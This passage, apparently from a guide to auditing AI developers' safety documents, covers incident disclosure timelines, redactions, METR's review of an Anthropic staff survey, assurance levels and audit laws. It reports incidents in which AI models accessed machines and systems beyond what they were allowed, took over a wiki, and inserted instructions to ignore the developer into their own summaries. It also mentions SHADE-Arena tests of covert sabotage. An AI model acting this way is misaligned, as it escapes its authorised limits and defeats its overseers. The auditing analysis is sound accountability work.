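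Testing before release may also cover too little of how people use a model. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that internal use of a model designed for long tasks had revealed failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI then built a new monitoring system and replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model logged in to its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to reach other employees' machines. The replay is good evidence that monitoring improved on known problems, but it can't show how well the system would catch new ones.

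Scope is also part of California's case against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. If that is right, an accurate description of the released models' safeguards would not cover the sessions that led to the Hugging Face attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that those sessions ran under strict control and constant oversight. Such an assurance would be about the sessions themselves, so OpenAI couldn't defend it by saying that readers had mistaken the scope. No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to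 the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### Checking incidents against dates

If a card leaves out an incident that happened before it was published, readers may reasonably wonder why. To answer them, the auditor needs to know when the incident happened, when the developer learned of it, when the card was published and when the public found out about the incident.

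People easily confuse when a behaviour occurred with when the developer noticed it. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports on model behaviour. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says OpenAI had "observed" the behaviour "in the last six months", but the earliest episode dated from October 2025, eleven months before. The description is accurate if OpenAI first noticed that episode within those six months, but wrong if it noticed at the time.

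#### Anthropic's test incidents

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| From April | Claude models breach three real organisations during tests |
| 23 July | Anthropic halts evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic publishes the system card for Claude Opus 5 |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses the breaches |

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the tests as misconfigured. The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

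Someone at Anthropic presumably knew of a problem by 23 July, but the dates don't show that the company hid it from readers of the card. A long card is mostly finished well before its release, and a developer may need several days to work out what happened and warn the organisations affected. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, like Meta and Moonshot AI, disclosed incidents "months after the fact". That is true counting from April, but Anthropic's disclosure came one week after it halted the evaluations.

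The breaches involved other models, so they don't contradict a test score for Opus 5. But they would qualify any statement that Anthropic tests its models in secure isolation, or that Claude models in general stay within the limits of a test. The auditor should check the card for such statements. If it contains one, Anthropic should have corrected it after 30 July, whatever the card's writers knew on 24 July.

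#### OpenAI's Medicare and wiki incidents

OpenAI learned in August 2026 that its models had gained access to a Medicare portal. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents OpenAI has admitted, apparently referring to the same event. An episode involving a dormant German wiki came to light at about the same time as the GPT-6 Astra release, so the episode and the release belong on one timeline.

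| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring | OpenAI agents take over the wiki |
| August | OpenAI learns of the Medicare access |
| 3 September | OpenAI publishes its documents on GPT-6 Astra |
| 4 September | Outside researchers publish a report on the wiki |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges that it hadn't disclosed the wiki episode |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes six other incidents and new disclosure rules |

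OpenAI found out about the portal in August, between three days and about a month before the Astra documents appeared. The auditor should ask which model was involved. Access by Astra or a closely related model could qualify a statement that Astra stays within its authorised limits, while access by another model would be relevant mainly to statements about OpenAI's monitoring.

The wiki incident is better documented because outsiders investigated it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and that they rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. An auditor can search other public records, such as uploads to software repositories. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after third parties reported them, according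 to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

OpenAI officials already knew about the wiki. The company said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had previously reported. An auditor can check the second reason by finding the earlier report. The wiki adds little if that report describes the same kind of behaviour at a similar scale, but if it describes only a handful of posts, 17,000 would change a reader's idea of how far such behaviour can go.

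OpenAI has also admitted that its disclosures used to be ad hoc and that it often held cases back for a later report or system card (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). Under that practice, an incident missing from one card might have been held for the next one.

By chance, some cards will come out after an incident but before its disclosure. Suppose a developer publishes 20 cards, addenda and risk reports a year at random times, and always takes 30 days to disclose an incident. At least one document will appear in that gap for about 80% of incidents. To show concealment, an auditor would need evidence of what people did, such as a draft from which someone removed the incident.

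### OpenAI's rules for disclosing misbehaviour

The rules that OpenAI published on 16 September make some of these questions easier to answer. OpenAI wants to disclose cases that provide useful evidence about how its models misbehave and where safeguards work or fail. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures* quotes the criteria, which cover:

- unauthorised actions, coordination between models and escapes from oversight, if they take a form not seen before
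- evidence that an alignment method or a safeguard may not work
- behaviour that "challenges a claim in a published safety assessment"

The last criterion is the most useful for auditing a card, because it ties each incident to a particular claim. The auditor can go through the known incidents and mark every claim in the inventory that one of them challenges. For example, one of the six September cases could challenge a claim such as "the model follows developer instructions". In that case, an unreleased model from the Astra family inserted instructions into its own summaries of earlier work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. It published the case 13 days after the documents on GPT-6 Astra, so an auditor should ask when OpenAI found the summaries and how closely the two models are related.

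Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams then decide how to handle it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

| Track | Time to publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer |

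OpenAI may issue a notice before an investigation ends, but legal, security and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them.

Even a developer that met these targets could publish a card that omits a known incident. If OpenAI had put a case on the 12-day track on 20 August 2026, the deadline would have been 8 September, five days after the Astra documents. A government portal belongs to a third party, so the Medicare case might have taken longer. A developer could close this gap by checking all open cases against a card's claims the day before release. If a case cast doubt on a claim, the developer could soften the claim without revealing the case.

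The criteria leave much to OpenAI's judgement. Its own staff decide whether behaviour challenges a published claim, and a vague claim is harder to challenge than a precise one. OpenAI says it favours disclosure when a case's significance is uncertain, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. It also warned that the first six reports were not a complete account of known cases and shouldn't be taken as evidence of how often models misbehave. For example, none of the six concerned a government website, so a reader who took them for a full list would have wrongly ruled out the Medicare access.

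### Redactions and private information

Some omissions are deliberate and visible. METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 and asked four questions about the text that Anthropic had removed:

- **Scope:** How much did the developer remove, and what sort of information was it?
- **Justification:** Are the reasons it gave in public right?
- **Balance:** Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
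- **Materiality:** Do they bear on any of the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report?

Anthropic had made five redactions, labeling four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found the labels broadly right, with two reservations. One of the four intellectual property redactions covered commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and METR would have described the public safety redaction as also protecting operational security. The first reservation could matter in a document that SB 53 governs, because the act permits redactions to protect trade secrets, and commercially sensitive information isn't always a trade secret.

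METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

But Anthropic had also told METR things that were in neither version of the report. For example, it had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, and the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Staff had done a basic check of those tasks, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also told METR about problems with its experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This omission made the model look more dangerous than it was, but it also made METR slightly more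 worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed mistakes.

METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published each piece of this private information, so its approval of the five redactions does not extend to Anthropic's other omissions. An auditor should ask the four questions about unmarked omissions too, starting with anything that changed the auditor's own mind.

Secrecy is easiest to justify when the detail would help an attacker and readers would reach the same conclusion without it. If leaving it out would change their conclusion, the developer can usually publish the result and withhold the method. It could report that testers got dangerous instructions from the model in 12 of 40 attempts without explaining how they did it. Some details may need to stay secret only for a time, such as a software flaw that hasn't been fixed yet, and the auditor can ask for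 a date on which the developer will reconsider.

The terms Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI in November 2026 apply a similar principle to an outside evaluator's own report. According to Apollo's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how that limits its findings.

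## Comparing the card with company records: the Claude Opus 4.6 survey

In February 2026, Anthropic supported an important safety claim mainly with a one-line summary of an internal survey. Unlike a marked redaction, such a summary doesn't show readers where something is missing. METR later obtained the survey questions and Anthropic's account of how it had handled the answers, so it is possible to trace the published claim back to the form that staff filled in.

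### The claim and its evidence

In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI-automated research as "very low". The argument went roughly like this:

1. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.
2. So it wasn't at, or very close to, the point of fully automating AI research, which Anthropic used as an early proxy for research in other important fields.
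3. So the risk from automated research in any field was very low.

By then, Anthropic's automated tests could no longer support the first step. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the ceiling on most of one set of internal research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if the score had been below 0.6. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its determination rested "primarily" on a survey of 16 technical staff.

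The survey result is therefore the claim in the inventory that most needs checking. Anthropic wrote in the risk report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The definition is in the next column of the same table. Anthropic had asked whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that organises a model's work).

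### Reading the two public documents together

Anthropic reported the survey twice in the system card. In a summary of the results, it wrote that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could be made into such a replacement. A page later, it wrote that eleven participants had first answered that replacement was unlikely within three months, three that it was likely, and two that it was already possible.

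Anthropic explained that it contacted all five because several had given other answers that didn't fit, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. It wrote that each either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It also warned that it expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous.

The risk report contains none of this. If Anthropic had added "after we contacted the five who first answered otherwise", many readers would have given the unanimous result less weight, so the sentence is a half-truth for someone who reads only the risk report. But the same section links to the system card, where Anthropic had already published the first answers, and that is strong evidence against concealment.

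Anthropic also left the 50% condition out of the system card's summary. So did SmarterX (2026), an AI education company, which told its readers that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. SmarterX also cited the 152% average productivity gain that staff reported. That figure is in the system card's results but not in the risk report's summary of the survey, so SmarterX's writer probably used the system card and either missed the first answers or left them out.

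Anthropic had set no pass mark before the survey, but it wrote in the system card that a model at the threshold should get many affirmative answers across most or all of the company's research domains. Five affirmative answers out of 16 arguably falls short of that, so Anthropic could have published the first answers in the risk report and defended the same conclusion without a unanimous result.

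### What the company records added

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) draws on correspondence with Anthropic and a confidential supplement that listed the survey questions and described the follow-up. METR started work on 6 March and published its review on 8 May.

#### The missing answer

One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be right, and it fits the explanation in the system card, but it would still mean that the person never answered no to the question. METR concluded that the sentence beginning "None of the participants believed" was inaccurate. It suggested reporting that one participant hadn't directly answered and that the other 15, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

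The missing person may have agreed with the other 15. Anthropic just had no answer that would let it say so.

#### The answer options and the wording

The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought replacement was almost impossible had to choose the same answer as someone who put the chance just under 50%.

Staff taking the "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" read at the start that it was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in ASL-4", so they could see that a high estimate might count towards stricter safeguards. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The opening is fairly even-handed, since it mentions ruling the level in as well as out, but the table's label encourages people to think about what the model lacks. METR treated the framing as a minor issue.

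The questionnaire also specified *modest* scaffolding improvements, but Anthropic dropped that word from the risk report. This made the published result slightly stronger than the participants' answers, because someone could think that major improvements would be enough but modest ones wouldn't. The difference may have mattered. In the system card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup on a piece of code with an experimental scaffold, compared with 190-fold with the standard one. Several survey participants also thought that the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level work but that its problems with context and tooling would take significant effort to fix.

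#### The follow-up

Anthropic had a sensible reason to contact people whose answers seemed inconsistent. But it contacted only people whose answers implied higher risk, so its corrections could only lower the count.

Suppose 12 of 16 people think replacement is unlikely and four think it is likely, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Three of the 12 will say "likely" and one of the four will say "unlikely", so six people in total will say "likely". If the company follows up with only those six, the three who misread the question will change their answers and the count will fall to three. It should be four, but the company has not followed up with the person who said "unlikely" by mistake.

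Anthropic could have avoided this by checking all 16 sets of answers for inconsistencies in both directions. Estimates of the productivity gain from the model ranged from 30% to 700%. If the person who reported 700% had also said that replacement was unlikely, Anthropic would have had reason to ask about that too.

METR also thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct message than in a survey. It saw no sign of strong pressure here, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. An auditor in the same position should ask for the messages themselves and each person's answers before and after the follow-up.

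### What the answers can show

The following calculation ignores the missing answer and assumes that all 16 people chose "unlikely". The system card indicates that they were judging their own research domains. If the 16 domains are different, multiplying the average probability estimate by 16 gives the number of domains in which staff expect the model to be able to replace an entry-level researcher.

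| Every respondent's estimate | People who choose "Unlikely (<50% chance)" | Domains in which replacement is expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 of 16 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 16 of 16 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 16 of 16 | 6.4 |

The survey result is the same in every row, so it can't be used to tell which row is true. In the last row, staff expect that within three months the model could replace entry-level researchers in about six of the 16 domains. That might still fall short of Anthropic's standard of most or all domains, but few people would call a 40% chance very low. Surveying more people in the same way wouldn't help, because 160 people who each thought the chance was 40% would all answer "unlikely".

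Correcting the miscount raises the upper limit on the average estimate by about three percentage points. With 16 answers below 50%, the average could be anything from 0% to just under 50%, so the answer scale already left a range of almost 50 points. With 15 such answers and one unknown, the average could be as high as about 53%, if the 16th person was certain that the model could do the job.

The real estimates were probably well below 40%. Staff complained that the model lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases, which doesn't sound like a description of a near-replacement. These comments support Anthropic's conclusion better than the tally does.

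The small sample also adds uncertainty. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees says yes, the 95% upper limit on the share of all employees who would say yes is about 17%. The five initial yes answers give a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 56%. Both calculations are rough because Anthropic deliberately picked people from different roles instead of choosing them at random.

METR also doubted the answers themselves, because its own randomised trials of AI's effect on developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects well. It was especially sceptical that they could predict how much a model they had barely used would improve with better tooling. Anthropic had acknowledged in the risk report that some of the use behind the survey involved earlier versions of Opus 4.6. METR recommended that future surveys describe what access participants had and for how long.

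An auditor should record the problems with the survey result separately because they call for different remedies:

| Problem | In this survey | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Inaccurate** | Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Correct the sentence |
| **True but uninformative** | Fifteen people put the chance below 50% | Repeat the survey with a finer scale |
| **Disclosed in one document and condensed in another** | The first answers and the follow-up are in the system card but not in the risk report | Add a sentence to the risk report |

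For the finer scale, METR suggested an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage.

### Why METR agreed with the conclusion

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it found that the evidence in the risk report was not enough to show this. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had that evidence.

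METR based its agreement on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any risk-relevant science, despite months of public use. Anthropic published the claim in February, before those months of use, so METR's later agreement doesn't show that the claim was well supported at the time.

In the system card, Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.6 had failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures bear more directly on the question than a staff forecast does, but Anthropic left them out of the risk report's table of evidence. METR privately received similar material, including examples of the model's mistakes, and considered it meaningful evidence that the risk was lower. It still thought it needed outside evidence to call the risk very low.

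Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. The first was that Anthropic gave no explicit reason to expect AI research to be automated before, say, weapons research. METR thought AI research probably would be automated first, but wanted an argument for it, ideally one comparing early signs of automation in different fields.

The other gap is between full automation and a large speed-up. AI systems might do all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction. That wouldn't be full automation, but METR thought it could still make AI progress much faster and lead to the dangers Anthropic was worried about. METR was therefore "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

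Anthropic had recognised this possibility in the same section of the risk report, where its recommendations for the industry cover models that "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. But its evidence on acceleration was mainly a low-confidence estimate that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year.

### What Anthropic changed

METR wrote one review of the risk report as it stood on 27 April and another that assumed Anthropic would clarify that one respondent had never directly answered the question and add the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements, so METR removed both issues from the second review. When it published both reviews on 8 May, METR (2026) recommended that readers use the first and wrote that it expected Anthropic to update the public risk report. The second review is therefore evidence of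 what METR expected Anthropic to change, but not evidence that Anthropic had made the changes.

The two edits would correct the description of the survey but leave its result just as uninformative. In the second review, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it still found significant problems with the reasoning.

Anthropic later changed a rating from the February report, but the change concerned safeguards against biological weapons, not the staff survey. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic had overlooked the platforms on which contractors gave feedback on its models. In August the company revised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

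By August, Anthropic also had a more informative measure. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes CoBench, which measures how often a model can diagnose the root cause of problems that Anthropic staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. An internal model scored 62.8%, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Readers can see how far each model is from the stated level, which they couldn't do with the February survey.

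According to Mowshowitz, many Anthropic engineers were by then starting to say that AI could fully replace junior employees within several months. They were judging newer models, so their view doesn't show that the February answers were wrong.

### What an outsider could have found

Most of the reasons to doubt the survey were public. Zvi Mowshowitz had only the system card when he wrote *Claude Opus 4.6*, and he was already alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead based on a survey of its own employees.

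| Problem | Where an auditor could find it |
|---|---|
| Only 16 people took part | Risk report |
| The question asked only whether the chance was over 50% | Risk report |
| Anthropic didn't justify using AI research as a proxy for other fields | Risk report |
| The argument mostly addressed full automation, not a large speed-up | Risk report |
| Five people first answered otherwise, and Anthropic reported contacting only them | System card |
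| Anthropic had set no pass mark in advance | System card |
| Staff couldn't choose an answer lower than "<50%" | Survey questions |
| The title and wording may have encouraged reassuring answers | Survey questions |
| Staff were asked about "modest" improvements | Survey questions |
| One person never directly answered | Correspondence about the follow-up |

A careful reader of the risk report could have worked out that "none" was compatible with everyone giving a 40% chance. But that reader couldn't have known whether Anthropic had more precise answers, such as 16 estimates of 2%, and had chosen to report them against a 50% threshold. The questionnaire shows that the survey collected no such answers, because staff had no way to give a lower estimate.

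Only the correspondence revealed the miscount. The system card made it harder to suspect, because it gave an explanation that seemed to account for all five first answers. An auditor without access to the company could still have asked Anthropic how each of the five respondents answered the original question after the follow-up.

### The sabotage review in March

Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model had received a better review in March. METR (2026) found the report's evidence "generally clearly represented" and agreed with its conclusion, but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also acknowledged that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

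A likely reason METR was more critical in May is that the case on automated research depended mainly on one survey, so the flaws in a single question weakened the whole argument. The sabotage report drew on many kinds of evidence, including tests of the model's behaviour, experiments on its ability to hide what it was doing, and the company's monitoring. Access alone doesn't explain the difference, because METR saw confidential material for both reviews.

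## Choosing the access and the auditor, and reporting the finding

METR found out about the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic told it. If Anthropic had wanted to hide the miscount, it could have left that detail out of its reply, and METR would probably never have known. So before starting, an auditor needs to agree with the developer on how much it will see and how much of that it may publish.

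### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can give. At higher levels, the auditor spends longer, has more access and accepts fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests; some attempts to break safeguards; interviews about who is responsible for what | Already possible |
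| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months | Samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the developer's tests; comparing policy with practice; checking that the tested model is the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years | Full access to all models; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027 |
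| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company; inspections at short notice | Several independent teams; hardware checks; rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates assume that companies and funders start investing heavily soon. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

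Anyone can notice some defects without special access, such as a summary that contradicts the body of the card or an argument that lacks a step. An AAL-1 auditor could probably show that the invented card's 98% refusal rate is misleading by holding its own long conversations with the model and measuring a rate near 71%. But it would be unlikely to discover that the developer already had this result, because an auditor at that level takes most of what the developer says at face value.

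An AAL-2 auditor would have a better chance, since it sees samples of the test logs and can ask staff about them. Brundage and colleagues say an audit at this level can detect cherry-picked results and gaps between a company's policies and what its staff do. A developer that deleted the logs might still avoid detection. An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. Only an AAL-4 auditor could expect to find small hidden runs or secret systems with the safeguards removed.

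The lower levels are better at catching mistakes than deception because the auditor mostly examines what the company provides. Suppose a developer lists 200 internal tests and the auditor repeats 20 of them, chosen at random. If 20 of the 200 are wrong because of careless work, the auditor has about an 89% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one is wrong, the chance is 10%. If the developer has left a damaging test off the list, the auditor can't find it this way, even by repeating all 200.

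To catch deception, the auditor has to find out whether the list is complete. The auditor can compare the company's total use of computing power with the work it has declared. This could reveal a large undeclared training run, but a refusal test uses so little computing power that it would hardly show. Employees are probably a better source for finding a missing test that small, so the protected whistleblowing channels that Brundage and colleagues recommend would matter more.

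### What companies have tried since

The closest thing to AAL-2 so far may be a set of agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, six researchers from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not draw out such behaviour.
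- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will see relevant code, datasets and training results, including available records of the models' reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch. This access resembles AAL-2 in depth but falls short of it in breadth, because it covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI decides which employees Apollo can talk to. OpenAI may also withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

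The other three agreements are even narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of some alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz points out that nobody in this group will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, which was the issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

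Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, has also planned audit pilots, but it doesn't appear to have published any results yet. Brundage explained in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute doesn't aim to become an auditor itself.

### How independent is the auditor?

In an appendix, METR described the terms of its May review of Anthropic's risk report. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic could check the review for sensitive information before publication. METR could say whether Anthropic had removed anything, and Anthropic removed nothing. But Anthropic could veto the whole review.

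METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, which weakened that veto. If the review had never appeared, people would have wondered why. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact reviews but not block them.

It got better terms on this point for a separate pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). None of the four could block the public report. But METR made other concessions:

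- A company could withdraw without anyone announcing it, at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
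- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

If companies can withdraw from an exercise silently, the published findings can be accurate and still make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies start an exercise, three have a serious problem, and two of those three withdraw. Readers see one company with a serious problem out of eight, so the rate appears to be 12.5% instead of 30%. Readers of METR's report know that four companies finished, but they can't tell whether any others started.

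Leaving out a claim the auditor can't defend is ordinary care, but it biases the report if the auditor keeps equally weak claims that favour the company. One safeguard is to have a colleague check every favourable sentence in the draft against the same standard of evidence.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the design of the pilot and its judgement calls. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a power imbalance between evaluators and AI companies. Without uniform rules, an evaluator often needs the company's permission to do its work.

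Brundage and colleagues recommend the usual protections against financial pressure. Lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company, payment shouldn't depend on the result, and an audit firm shouldn't rely too much on one client. Other fields often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. That cap would be hard to meet here, because a firm that earned all its fees equally from five frontier developers would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and suggest that the cap may need to be higher.

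It would also help if someone other than the company's managers chose the auditor. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could do this, since the company set it up to help hold the company to its public mission. The trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but it hadn't done so for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz.

### When the audit report misleads

An audit report, like a system card, can be accurate but misleading. After three weeks of testing through an API, an auditor might truthfully write that it "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", a phrase from Brundage and colleagues' example for AAL-1. The developer could then announce that independent auditors had found no evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Many readers would conclude that the model lacks this ability, although an AAL-1 audit can easily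 miss abilities that take skilled prompting to draw out.

One remedy is for the auditor to approve the company's public summary as fair before its release. Another is for the auditor to publish the context, as *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes. An audit card explains the auditor's choices, assumptions and limitations, and covers six subjects. The right-hand column below applies these subjects to METR's May review.

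| Subject | What to disclose | METR's review of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Who** | The auditors' expertise and background | METR, which acknowledged lacking expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity |
| **What** | Scope, purpose, and what would make the findings out of date | Risks from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models; not Claude Mythos Preview |
| **How** | Methods, and how to interpret the results | Rated five claims on reasoning, information and METR's own agreement |
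| **Access** | What the auditors could see, and their time and resources | Survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, but not the conversations themselves |
| **Integrity** | How the company chose and paid the auditors; conflicts of interest | A nondisclosure agreement and a possible veto |
| **Review** | Independent checks; how to get errors corrected | Anthropic saw drafts; METR promised a further review if later changes materially affected its opinions |

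Staufer and colleagues looked for this information in 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. Only seven specified what access and resources the evaluators had. Three covered how evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, mostly for people hired to provide human scores for comparison. None stated when its findings would go out of date. Some of these gaps are unsurprising, because many of the reports were developers' own model cards, with no outside auditor to describe. Not stating when findings would go out of date is harder to excuse, since this applies to a developer's own test results too.

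METR's pilot report shows how much context can matter. It states at the top that, except where METR notes otherwise, companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A reader might infer that they removed very little of interest, but a footnote explains that several interesting details supporting METR's key claims were removed. Someone could easily quote the first statement without the second.

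### Audit laws and pledges

SB 53 makes large developers describe how far outside evaluators were involved, but doesn't make them hire any. By June 2026, Illinois had gone further and passed SB 315, under which auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The auditors don't assess whether the framework is adequate, so a company with a vague one could pass easily. Under SB 315, an auditor of GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to decide whose reading of OpenAI's framework was right.

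California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors. SB 813, introduced the same year, proposed state-approved private bodies that could certify AI developers, giving them some protection in lawsuits. As introduced, neither bill would have required a developer to hire an auditor.

In June, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill under which auditors would also have judged whether a company's precautions were adequate. The draft didn't require companies to follow the auditors' advice, and it would have blocked states from regulating AI development for three years. By November the two were promoting the FRONTIER Act, a proposed law that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Miranda Bogen, who directs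 the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside testers can't change what companies do unless other measures back them up.

A September paper that Bogen co-wrote notes that most industry proposals for audits concern catastrophic risk. Like SB 53, these audits would not cover refusals of requests about scams or harassment.

The main promise now in force is the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. NPR quotes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing the companies' safety practices, but that phrase alone could describe an audit at any of the four levels.

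OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more on 12 September, when he matched Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. IT Pro reports that OpenAI presented its November agreements as the first phase of a longer programme and as support for its commitments under the accord, but according to Mowshowitz, it didn't mention Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak to only some of its staff, so they have much less access than employees. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that he had seen auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. OpenAI's statement about the accord may well be true, but a reader who knew only about the accord would think OpenAI was doing everything it had promised.

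### Grading the defect

METR gives each issue one of three grades. A *minor* issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A *significant* issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the key conclusion. A *critical* issue is likely to affect the key conclusion.

Accountants make a similar distinction when they give an opinion on a company's accounts:

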